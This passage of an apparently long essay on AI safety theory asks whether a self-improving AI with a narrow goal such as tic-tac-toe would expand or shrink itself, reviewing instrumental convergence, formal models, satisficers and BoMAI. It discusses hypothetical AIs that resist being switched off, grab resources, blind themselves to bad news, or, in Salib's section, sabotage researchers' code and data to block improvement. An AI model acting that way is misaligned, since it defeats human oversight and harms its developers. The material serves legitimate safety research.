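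It could also happen if the programmers made the proof the AI's only final goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for the sake of other things and need someone alive to read it, but an AI told only to find the proof is not given this context.

The case for wanting more computing power is much more direct here than with 1 + 1, because it does not need to rest on a doubt of one part in several thousand trillion. Nobody knows how to prove the hypothesis, so an AI that is still searching for a proof improves its chances with every computer it adds. It also needs its general mathematical ability, because nobody can say which ideas the proof will require. The example is therefore good evidence that a narrow goal can call for great ability, but it does not support the claim that a trivial goal does.

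Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that increasing one's own effectiveness is convergent because typical final goals need constant tending, or at least benefit from it. He made an exception for once-off goals, which no future event can undo once they have been achieved. After an AI achieves such a goal, its continued existence has no value for the goal. Winning a single game of tic-tac-toe is a goal of this kind, at least if the AI is certain that it won, while winning an endless series of games needs constant tending.

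He also thought that "survival" was not quite the right name for the convergent goal. An AI wants the future to contain some effective entity with its final goals, and keeping itself running is just a simple way to ensure this. Another AI with the same goals, arriving from the star Aldebaran, would do as well. If the first AI trusted the newcomer to look after its tic-tac-toe games, it could give up its own general abilities without abandoning anything it cared about.

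### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their universe consists of n regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step an agent chooses an action for each region. The actions available depend on the resources it assigns there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility depends only on the final state s of the universe and is a sum over the regions:

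U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent always picks a strategy with the highest possible utility. It is indifferent to a region if that region contributes the same amount to its utility whatever happens there. People who live in such a region would like the agent to leave it alone, and the two researchers asked when the agent would do so.

They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gains resources from a region without any permanent loss. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later replace it. If a cheap lunch exists in a region the agent doesn't care about, and it doesn't interfere with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This is a weak result, because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone.

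The stronger result needs one more condition. If the resources the agent could take from this region would let it reach a better outcome across the other regions than it could reach without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from this region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about this region, as long as it would gain more in the others than the most it could lose in this one.

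They illustrate this with a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit, which destroys it permanently, and uses one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of two bits each, and the agent cares only about the first, where both bits are 0. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one bit in the first to get the energy to change the other, and ends with a single 1. It therefore burns both bits in the second region instead, which gives it enough energy to change both bits in the first to 1s.

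Now suppose that both bits in the first region are already 1, so the agent has the best possible outcome before it does anything. It neither gains nor loses by burning the second region, so the model permits it to burn the region or leave it alone. The condition for the stronger result fails because nothing is better than u, and in the model taking resources is no longer better than leaving them. The same is true of a trivial goal that the agent has fully achieved.

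Threats and doubts could change that, but the model can barely represent them. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so it is never unsure whether it has succeeded. It is also outside the universe it acts on, so the model cannot easily represent someone switching it off or the agent making itself more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest workarounds, such as a state of some region in which the agent loses every useful action, or resources that let it act more often, but call these somewhat ad hoc. They add that real programs must rely on approximations and may never find the strategies that a perfect maximiser would use. Omohundro welcomed the model as a great start. The model supports his claim about resources only for goals that the agent has not yet fully achieved, so it does not cover the case of perfect tic-tac-toe.

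### Convergence on a single design

Omohundro told his audience in Memphis that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would converge on a particular architecture as it learned and improved itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) described a similar intuition that seed AIs of any initial design will end up with the same software if they are trying to become superintelligent. This software would resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs infinite computing power to make perfectly rational decisions, but a real computer could run it.

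Yampolskiy starts from the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit. Different systems would reach the limit by different routes, then try to run faster by shortening their code, until they all found the smallest program with that level of ability. He says they would not converge if intelligence has no limit, if several equally short programs reach the limit, or if the systems lack general intelligence and are suited to different environments.

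So the different designs he describes also converge on a minimal program, but one with the greatest possible ability. They all start with the aim of superintelligence, and his argument does not show that a system with another goal would adopt that aim. Elsewhere in the paper he notes that once a game such as draughts has been completely solved, play cannot improve further. A seed AI whose only goal concerns such a game has no obvious reason to converge with the other designs.

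*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, questions whether even the goals on Bostrom's list are convergent. It considers an agent called Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and asks whether we should expect her to choose actions that promote her survival or make her more intelligent. It concludes that the odds are no better than even, although instrumental rationality does bias her choices in three other ways. One critic replied that the paper's models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources now to have more options later. This dispute is about what is likely when we know almost nothing about an agent's desires, whereas we know the tic-tac-toe AI's goal and can work out which instrumental goals serve it.

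### Why chess programs show no such drives

Chess programs have a simple goal and play better than any human, yet none has resisted being unplugged. Critics on LessWrong said this plainly refuted Omohundro, who had used chess as his example, and that infinite computing power would make no difference. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, also objects to the argument in its blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), interpreting it as a claim about existing kinds of AI.

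The usual reply is that a chess program represents only the board. It searches through positions that could follow from the current one and discards the unpromising ones. With infinite computing power it would search every line of play to the end and never make a mistake, but no line of play includes a plug or a person reaching for it. The program therefore cannot plan to stop someone from unplugging it, even if doing so would help it win more games. On this account, the chess program and Omohundro's robot have the same goal but work differently.

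Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, and one of his defenders conceded that he should have made clear that this meant general intelligence, not just great strength at one task. Another participant thought that even a flexible, learning AI would have limited room to grow if it could sense only the chess game. Others doubt that even a general AI would have these drives unless its designers built them in.

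A lookup table, like a chess program, cannot take into account that it might be unplugged. Self-protection can therefore give the AI a reason to stay general only before the rewrite, while it can still foresee dangers that the table could not handle. This requires knowledge of the outside world, which a seed AI may not have. If it had learned to program by studying only its own code and the rules of tic-tac-toe, it would know how much time and memory its general abilities use, but nothing of the owners, burglars and power cuts that might justify them. Every reason it could understand would then favour replacing itself with the table.

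## The view that neither outcome follows unless it is designed in

The arguments for shrinking and for growth both assume that an AI with a goal will look for better ways to achieve it. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, denied this. He thought an AI would use only as much of its general intelligence as its designers gave it an incentive to use. The economist Joshua Gans and the law professor Peter Salib think a capable AI may even have a reason not to improve itself, because it might lose control of the result.

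### Kruel's argument

One of Kruel's examples was an AI told to reach Africa, but not how or by when. It could wait for continental drift to carry it there. A person would find this stupid because people care about time, but the AI would be following its instructions. Similarly, an AI that is supposed to fill the universe with paperclips could wait for random fluctuations to produce them. Kruel compared such an AI to a human infant without any drive to avoid pain, find food or gain status. The infant would have the same potential as any other, but Kruel did not expect it to grow up and try to become rich or rule a country.

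He took the same view of self-preservation. Before a program can avoid dying, someone has to define death for it, for example by deciding whether it dies when it stops computing or when it moves to different hardware.

Kruel argued against runaway growth, but his reasoning also counts against an AI shrinking itself. If the designers tell an AI to play perfect tic-tac-toe and don't specify any preference about time or memory, it has no more reason to delete its language ability than to take over the world.

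He also had an argument about AIs that do have an incentive to improve:

1. An AI can improve itself only if it can tell a better version from a worse one.
2. To do this it needs a detailed standard. If it doesn't know what a paperclip is, it can't tell whether a rewrite has made it better at producing them.
3. A standard detailed enough to guide the AI to superhuman ability will also contain limits, such as how many paperclips to make and what resources to use.
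4. Builders who can write such a standard can therefore write the limits, which are the easier part.
5. So it is unlikely that builders will get everything right except the limits, and end up with an AI that never stops improving.

Kruel asked why an AI told to become faster than any human racing driver would keep improving once it had succeeded. He compared such an AI to a self-driving car that protects itself perfectly in a crash but somehow runs over as many people as possible.

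Kruel's claim was about likelihood. He accepted that an AI capable of unlimited self-improvement would be dangerous, and he donated to the Singularity Institute. But he expected most projects to fail much earlier, at the difficult step of getting an AI to improve itself at all. One critic replied that a single exception would be enough to pose the danger, even if 999 other AIs never improved themselves. If each of 1,000 projects has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of producing a runaway AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

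### Results and means

Premise 3 is the weakest step, because a standard for judging results need not specify anything about the means. A description of a paperclip can be exact to a fraction of a millimetre without specifying how many to make or what to make them from.

One participant applied this to motor racing. An AI that could not win on the track might make money on the financial markets, buy the other teams and sack their best drivers. It might also release a virus that halved everyone's reaction speed. The participant argued that it could then win without breaking the rules of Formula 1, which don't cover everything someone might do away from the track.

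The tic-tac-toe goal, "never lose", has the same gap. The standard is exact, since every finished game either meets it or doesn't, but a program can meet it by playing perfectly or by disabling every opponent before the game starts. Designers who want only perfect play have to specify more than "never lose".

They could add limits on the means. Another participant suggested telling the AI to build ten paperclips with ten kilojoules of energy in total, and not to worry too much if it failed. A later essay, *Chaining the evil genie*, defends constraints of this sort against the objection that people will always miss a loophole. A constraint only has to make the harmful plan worse for the AI than the alternatives. Suppose a plan to seize a factory would gain the AI G units of utility compared with its next best plan, and there is a chance q that it would trigger a penalty of P units. The AI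 will prefer the other plan if

q × P > G

This supports Kruel's claim that limits are fairly easy to write, but it contradicts the claim that a detailed standard already contains them. If limits must be added separately, builders can forget them or set the penalty too low. Kruel thought faulty software usually just fails to do its job. His critics replied that much software does its job despite serious faults. They mentioned buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. These have caused many security failures in programs that worked well enough to be useful.

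### Where the incentive comes from

The critics did not accept the Africa example either. They argued that a chess programmer tells the program to aim for checkmate and leaves it to find the moves. If two lines of play both lead to mate in three, the program may take whichever it found first. Kruel answered that a program still needs some measure for comparing its options, and that on a measure that ignores time, waiting is as good as going.

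One reply was that any risk of breaking down makes waiting slightly worse. Suppose that being in Africa is worth 100 units to the AI, and that it has a 0.00001 per cent chance of breaking down each year. Waiting a year would therefore lose it 0.00001 units on average. If nothing else separates the options, even this small loss will make an AI that maximises expected utility leave now.

Kruel granted this for an AI that could calculate expected utilities for events in the real world, including its own breakdown. But he thought such an AI was a very sophisticated design that nobody would produce by accident. Another participant noticed that the two sides were imagining different machines. Kruel's machine receives a task, carries it out and displays a message when it has finished. His critics' machine maximises a utility function for as long as it exists. Given the task of playing one perfect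 game of tic-tac-toe, Kruel's machine plays it with the abilities it has and then stops, without expanding or reducing itself. The critics' machine may do either, depending on its utility function.

To rewrite itself, a Gödel machine needs a proof searcher as well as a goal. Without the searcher, the solver would go on playing as before, even with the same utility function. So Kruel was right that a goal does not produce rewrites by itself. But the designer did not have to specify a drive to grow or shrink, because one general search can lead to either.

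One of Kruel's critics described something similar in a system that learns by trial and error. The system finds that certain actions improve its model of the world, and that a better model leads to more paperclips. It then takes those actions more often, without anyone having to list a better model among its goals.

Most builders will want to include a search of this kind. As one commenter remarked, an AI that waits for continental drift is indistinguishable from a program that does nothing, which nobody sets out to build. People generally want an AI to solve their problem soon, so they have a reason to give it a preference for speed and some means of finding faster methods. Even if Kruel is right that self-improvement has to be designed in, that requirement is a weak safeguard because many designers have reasons to include it.

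### Standards that change

Experience with self-improving systems supports Kruel's claim that they need a standard. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that such systems tend to improve for a while and then plateau. The level they reach generally depends on how good the system is and how well its builders measure improvement. In one example, an agent edits its own code, runs a set of tests and keeps the version that passes more of them. Once it passes every test, it can no longer use the score to tell which of two versions is better.

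The AI Kruel had in mind stops because it has reached a limit its builders chose, whereas the coding agent may stop because its tests are too easy, even though its builders would like it to continue.

University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system designed to get around this problem. Its evaluators improve together with the agents they judge, while a set of reliable checks keeps the process anchored. The researchers tried it on writing and reviewing scientific papers, and on writing and grading Mathematical Olympiad-level proofs. Papers by the improved writers had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times as high, and the improved graders were 9 per cent more accurate. The result for graders is firmer evidence because the researchers measured it against known correct answers, while the judges who accepted the papers were AI agents.

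The builders of this system supplied reliable checks, and the evaluators developed from those, so the builders did not have to write a complete standard in advance. This weakens premise 2 of Kruel's argument. It also makes premise 3 less plausible, because people who have not written the whole standard may not know what limits it will contain.

### Gans's model

An AI with a clear incentive to improve itself may have a stronger incentive not to. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, used an economic model to show how an AI could choose not to. This differs from the usual view, stated in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if AIs can improve themselves, "they probably will".

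Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker agents own. Each human has a strength s between 0 and 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources held by people of strength s. The AI wants to make paperclips and starts with strength 0. It can raise its strength to y by spending c(y) in resources, which lets it take the resources of everyone weaker. It therefore chooses y to make this quantity as large as possible:

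∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

If f(s) is greater than c′(s) at every level, the AI gains more from robbing the next person than it spends on becoming strong enough to do so. It keeps getting stronger until y = 1, when it is stronger than every human and can take everything.

So far the AI has been able to increase its own strength directly. Gans then makes two assumptions. An AI can improve only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. The paperclip AI now has the same difficulty as a human who switches on a powerful machine. Gans says that the creator has a control problem if three conditions hold:

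- The new AI and its creator have different interests.
- The new AI could use more resources than the creator and all weaker agents hold between them.
- The new AI is stronger than its creator.

When all three hold, the creator loses everything it has. A power-seeking AI would spend all its resources on gaining more power and return none to the paperclip AI, which would then make no paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least some paperclips if it leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. Gans concludes that no AI with another goal will switch on an AI that specialises in power.

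The paperclip AI can still use research AIs to find better ways of making paperclips. The research AIs do not gather power themselves, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them, and they have the same reason as their creator not to switch on a power-seeking AI. In this model, the paperclip AI gets better at its task but obtains resources only through voluntary trade, so it cannot leave humans worse off.

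Gans argues that the paperclip AI could not avoid the problem by telling the power-seeking AI to hand over whatever it collects, because the power-seeking AI could never be sure that its job was finished. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would have reason to keep running, and perhaps to gather more power in case it was needed.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that improvement requires separate AIs. Gans acknowledges that the result fails for an integrated AI that can improve itself and commit its later versions to its original goal. A Gödel machine is close to such an AI. If its axioms are correct, it need not guard against a successor with different goals, because it evaluates every rewrite by its present utility function.

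### Salib's argument

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tried to reach a similar conclusion with weaker assumptions. He noted that a review of safety research from 2017 had called Gans's assumptions highly debatable. Salib first posted his own paper in May 2023, a year before the legal publication Lawfare published it. His argument has five main steps:

1. An AI cannot assume that a more capable successor will share its goals.
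2. A more capable successor with different goals would threaten the original.
3. An AI able to improve itself will probably understand this threat before it knows how to give a successor its own goals.
4. Such an AI will therefore choose not to improve itself until it can do so safely.
5. AIs with this preference could probably work together to resist improvement, even if competition pushed them towards it.

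When Salib writes that an AI "fears" its successor, he means that it would act as if it did.

A successor may still threaten the AI that created it even if the two are given the same goal. Salib considers a paperclip AI that trains a successor with the same objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training. If the formula rewards each AI only for paperclips it makes itself, the successor becomes a rival for metal. If the two AIs share a single score, they may still learn to value different things. Suppose the original learned to make paperclips by bending metal and came to value bending for its own sake. The successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. It would make more paperclips, but the original would see this as a failure.

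Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests. Each chest required one key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

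Readers asked why the AI couldn't modify itself, so that there would be no successor to compete with. Salib answered that a change to its own code could also change its goals, and the changed AI would not want to change back. He considered faster hardware safer. But the AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice, and thinking much faster might also alter its priorities.

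The case for step 3 depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognising the threat, improving itself, and keeping a successor's goals the same as its own. If it recognises the threat first, it waits until it has the other two abilities. If it learns to control a successor's goals first, it can improve itself as soon as it is able to. Salib expects recognition to come first and control last, because most people can understand the danger of a powerful AI with different goals, but only a few can advance the technology, and nobody knows how to guarantee the resulting AI's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

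Developers may continue to train more capable systems even if cautious AIs object. Salib thought a few such AIs might resist by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data. This is a much stronger claim than that an AI would leave its own code alone, and it requires AIs with different goals to cooperate against their developers.

Critics of the paper argued that some improvements carry little risk to the AI's goals, such as running on more processors or adopting a faster algorithm that the AI has proved equivalent to the old one. *Levels of AI self improvement* takes a middle position. Large changes offer greater gains but also greater dangers for the AI, including a halt, a loss of its goals or a war between versions, so an AI that is not under threat will probably prefer gradual changes. This would slow growth without preventing it. There may also be a selection effect, because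 AIs that care little about keeping their goals would be the first to improve themselves.

### The table as a successor

Gans's and Salib's premises give an AI a reason not to create a more capable successor. Neither considers an AI that replaces itself with something less capable, but the same premises give it no reason to avoid becoming a lookup table for tic-tac-toe. The table has no interests, no use for extra resources and no way to seize them, so it does not create a control problem in Gans's sense. Salib's argument requires a successor with different goals and a greater ability to pursue them, whereas a lookup table has no goals and will never acquire any because it can't learn.

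A table is also much easier to check than a general successor. Salib points out that the goals of a trained AI are spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can read. The AI can test a table with 96 entries against every sequence of moves an opponent could make. It could run the same test on a more capable general successor, but a perfect result would not show what else that successor might do.

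If Salib is right, the case for growth is weaker even when the goal is to play as many games of tic-tac-toe as possible. The AI might want a more capable successor to protect its computer and acquire others, but it could not be sure that the successor would care about tic-tac-toe. This uncertainty alone would not make the AI shrink, since it may prefer to stay as it is and guard the computer with its existing abilities.

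Salib's account of how goals develop raises one difficulty for shrinking. He expects trained AIs to have goals that refer to themselves, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does and not for what others do. Suppose an AI wants to play perfect games itself, and "itself" means the present general program. It would not value games played by the table, so it would have a reason not to overwrite itself with the table. An AI that only wants the games on its computer to go well would not have this objection.

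## Whether a goal can ever be finished

Small changes in the wording of the tic-tac-toe goal led to opposite results, although every version was narrow. The dispute depends more on whether the AI can finish the goal, that is, reach a point after which general ability no longer helps.

### Three features of a goal

A goal may concern the output of a computation or a state of the world. Anyone can check whether a table contains a non-losing reply to every position it can meet, and nothing that happens later will change the answer. Whether a computer gets through tonight's game without losing also depends on the power supply, the camera and the opponent. The argument about the AI that has to add one and one shifts from the first kind of goal to the second. Although no one can change the sum, people could interfere with the computers on which the AI keeps checking it.

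A goal may also end at a fixed time or run on for ever. And it may ask for success with at least a certain probability, or for the highest probability the AI can achieve. Here are five versions of the tic-tac-toe goal:

| Goal | Concerns | Ends | Asks for | Does a minimal program exhaust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a non-losing reply to every position that can come up | Output | No end | Correct replies | Yes |
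| Have at least a 99 per cent chance of finishing tonight's game without losing | World | Tonight | A threshold | Yes, on a reliable computer |
| Have the highest possible chance of finishing tonight's game without losing | World | Tonight | The maximum | Not quite, because small risks remain until the game is over |
| Play a game every day, and lose or miss no more than 1 per cent of them | World | No end | A threshold | Only while the computer keeps running and the rules stay the same |
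| Play as many games as possible without losing | World | No end | The maximum | No |

For the goal about output, a threshold and a maximum are equivalent, because a table that has passed a complete check is correct. They differ for the goal about tonight's game, because an AI maximising its chance of success could also run the table on two computers or watch for a faulty camera. It therefore has a reason to keep its general abilities, but only for that evening.

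### Endless tasks and unpredictable environments

Whether a goal ends doesn't fully determine whether a self-improving AI would reduce itself to a specialised program. The machine that Schmidhuber expected to gain "by becoming dumb" has an endless task, which is to repeat one action forever. In the same paper, he describes a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots with limited supplies, in surroundings it only partly knows. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, and it dies when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at most. Although this task has a fixed end, the robot has to explore, remember and predict to do it well.

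The two machines need different abilities because the lever always works and always gives a reward, while the robot's next depot could be anywhere. General ability is worth keeping when the environment can produce events that affect the goal and that no fixed response can handle. An opponent who moves at random is unpredictable, but the table has a reply to each move. The weather is also unpredictable, but it usually has no effect on the game. A power cut does affect the game, but a battery that switches on automatically is a fixed response to it. A burglar who adapts to the defences is harder to handle with a fixed response.

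The length of the task still matters indirectly, because a longer task gives rare events more chances to happen. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of something the table cannot handle. Most people would ignore that risk for a single day, but over a century of daily games, the chance of at least one such event is about 97 per cent. If the daily chance were zero, a century of games would be no more demanding than a single day.

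### A threshold on probability

The simplest way to make a goal finishable is to count it as complete once the estimated probability of success passes a certain level, as already suggested for the AI that has to add one and one. A level of 99 per cent changes the third goal in the table into the second.

The proposal works less well for a goal that continues over time. If the AI must be 99 per cent sure of getting through a century of daily games without a single failure, the daily risk has to be below about 1 in 3.6 million. A table with a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 is far too unreliable. If the games never end, any constant daily risk above zero makes the probability of never failing zero, so the AI would have to keep reducing the risk forever. Allowing a proportion of failures, as the fourth goal does, avoids this problem, but someone or something still has to replace broken computers.

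An AI could also meet a threshold by shielding its estimate of success from new evidence instead of trying to secure the win. In a forum discussion of such limits, one participant considered an AI that must never let its expected success fall below a target. Once it reached the target, it could blind itself or turn itself off so that no bad news could lower the estimate. A tic-tac-toe AI, for example, might disconnect its camera as soon as it had a winning position. Designers can reduce this danger by basing the goal on the game's actual result, but the AI must still act on an estimate that may be wrong.

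### Armstrong's satisficer

Designers can also set a threshold on expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of possible outcomes. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches the threshold, whereas a maximiser looks for the best option. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips, it has met the target, so it makes no more and does not keep recounting the existing ones.

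This sounds like a good way of preventing runaway growth. But Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might turn itself into a maximiser, on the basis of this inequality:

E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So unless other agents punish maximisers, a maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer with the same utility function, U. If a satisficer is below its target and could reach it only by a complicated plan, it may be simpler for it to become a maximiser and carry out the plan as one, provided that rewriting itself is easy.

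Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about how often this would happen. One of them supplied a case in which only the rewrite works. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take a prize of nine or refuse it and get ten. The satisficer knows that it would accept the nine, because nine is enough. Its expected prize is therefore

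½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below the target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

So the satisficer rewrites itself before the show begins.

The example assumes that the satisficer decides one step at a time. If it could choose a strategy for the whole show and stick to it, it would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. This is true on the game show, where only the best strategy reaches the target. If several strategies reach the target, the satisficer can choose among them by whatever rule it had before.

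The agent's behaviour also depends on whether the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. A critic proposed capping the outcome instead, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The gamble is then worth 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent makes nine paperclips in the ordinary way. But this agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it may keep checking whether it really has nine. Armstrong and the critic eventually agreed about how each design would behave, but disagreed mainly about which one to call a satisficer.

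Armstrong's argument barely applies to tic-tac-toe. If the target is a 99 per cent chance of not losing a game, the general AI may already meet it, and so would the table. A maximiser can't do better than never losing, and writing the table is at least as easy as writing a maximiser. The argument becomes relevant if the target is a million games a day on a computer that can only manage a thousand. The satisficer then needs more computers, and building a maximiser may be the easiest way to get them.

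When several options reach the target, a satisficer needs a rule for choosing between them, and the definition of a satisficer does not include one. A tic-tac-toe satisficer could leave itself unchanged, replace itself with the table or become a maximiser. If the rule is to take the first acceptable option it finds, the result depends on the order of its search. A rule favouring the option that uses the fewest resources would probably lead to the table.

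Giving up maximisation also does not, in general, remove the incentive to acquire resources. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that many ways of making decisions, from optimal to random, are retargetable, which roughly means that changing the goal setting would direct the same procedure towards different outcomes. They also found that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power. Their result concerns tendencies across many possible goals, so it is a reason to distrust satisficing as a general safeguard. It does not overturn a direct calculation for a known goal that a table already achieves.

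Some designs aim for a set value instead of a maximum or minimum. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes several, and in the simplest, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. If the target is nine paperclips, an expected value of a million is as much a failure as an expected value of zero. The agent therefore has no direct reason to become a maximiser, since a maximiser would overshoot. But a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 9 × 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips also has an expected value of exactly nine, so this goal alone gives the agent no reason to turn down the gamble.

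### A penalty on effort

Instead of limiting success, the designers can charge for the work. In a discussion of *In Praise of Maximizing With Some Caveats* (2015), one participant pointed out that nothing prevents the cost of searching from being part of the problem that an agent optimises. Real deadlines and impatient customers are good reasons to include it. If V is the value of success, p(e) the probability of success after e hours of effort, and c the charge per hour, the AI maximises

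V × p(e) − c × e

Suppose further checking would raise p from 0.99 to 0.999, an improvement worth 0.009V. If the charge is a thousandth of V per hour, the AI will spend at most nine hours checking. It then stops even though it is still uncertain, and nobody has to choose a probability at which the goal counts as complete.

Of the three limits, a penalty on computing resources gives an AI the clearest reason to shrink, provided that it covers memory as well as time. The other two, thresholds and satisficing, only allow the AI to stop.

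But the penalty has to be the right size. If someone makes the reward for a win a hundred times as valuable and leaves the penalty unchanged, it becomes worth spending 900 hours on the same check. If the penalty is too high and the goal is only never to lose, the AI does best by switching off without playing. In an endless task, the penalty can even encourage growth for a time. If improving itself would save an AI an hour every day, it has good reason to spend 100 hours on the improvement, unless it expects to stop within about three months.

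It is also hard to define effort so that nothing is left out. A penalty on the AI's own computing time does not cover work done by another program on somebody else's computer, or by a person the AI has persuaded to help. Armstrong's readers raised the same problem with satisficers. A satisficer that is forbidden to rewrite itself could still build a separate maximiser, which would keep gathering resources after the satisficer's own goal was met. So the penalty has to cover the consequences of the AI's actions, which are much harder to measure than its running time.

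### A reward confined to an episode

All these limits concern how much success or effort is enough. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) instead limit the time over which success counts. Their paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describes an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that learns to do general tasks but eventually has no reason to seek influence over the outside world.

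BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In the 2019 version of the paper, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This continues for a fixed number of steps, called an episode. If the operator opens the door and leaves, the episode ends. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase the reward for the current episode, and it can't affect anything outside until the door opens. By then it can't earn any more reward for that episode, so a plan to take over the outside world would not increase its reward.

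The agent starts with a large collection of world models, programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will receive. It adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it takes the most probable model and works out which actions would bring the most reward under that model. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This is more likely the more the agent expects to learn from the mentor, and the probability falls towards zero as less remains to be learned. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get, provided the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are among the possibilities the agent considers from the start.

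A wrong model could still make the agent ambitious. The model might predict every reward so far correctly but imply that some change outside the room would raise the reward for the present episode. To exclude such models, the researchers assign a lower initial probability to models that need more memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with this mistake needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually stops using models with this mistake approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases.

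Their evidence for the assumption is modest. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof covers only the long run, though they give informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. They call the algorithm "wildly intractable" because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

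*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) contrasts BoMAI with AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI would probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer, and it would seize permanent control of that key if it could. BoMAI could reach the same belief without seizing the key, because any control it gained after the episode would come too late.

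This means that a highly intelligent AI with a narrow goal need not take an interest in the outside world. If BoMAI's episodes were games of tic-tac-toe, it would have no reason to protect its computer or improve itself for later games, so one of the main arguments for growth no longer applies. But the result does not show that BoMAI would shrink, because Cohen and colleagues did not give it the option of deleting its own software, and its reward does not depend on how much computing it uses.

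Whether the table would fully achieve BoMAI's goal depends on who gives the reward. Cohen and colleagues say an automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks. If it correctly gives full reward for every game the agent does not lose, the table already earns as much as possible. A human operator who types the reward by hand can make mistakes, give in to persuasion or respond to threats, so general intelligence might increase the reward without improving the play. Cohen and colleagues think the operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing once he was outside.

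BoMAI's time limit is part of its code. An AI that acquires its goals through training may learn a goal with no time limit, such as solving a given problem, although training will discourage it from giving up reward during an episode for success after it ends. Designers who want a goal to end therefore have to build in an endpoint or find a way to check that the AI has learned one.

### Long, varied goals and models of the world

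An agent with a sufficiently wide range of goals has to know a lot about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states. In any state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the current state, acts without randomness, and can get from any state to any other.

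A goal in their model is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. Some goals offer alternative sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is competent up to depth n if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

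|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001.

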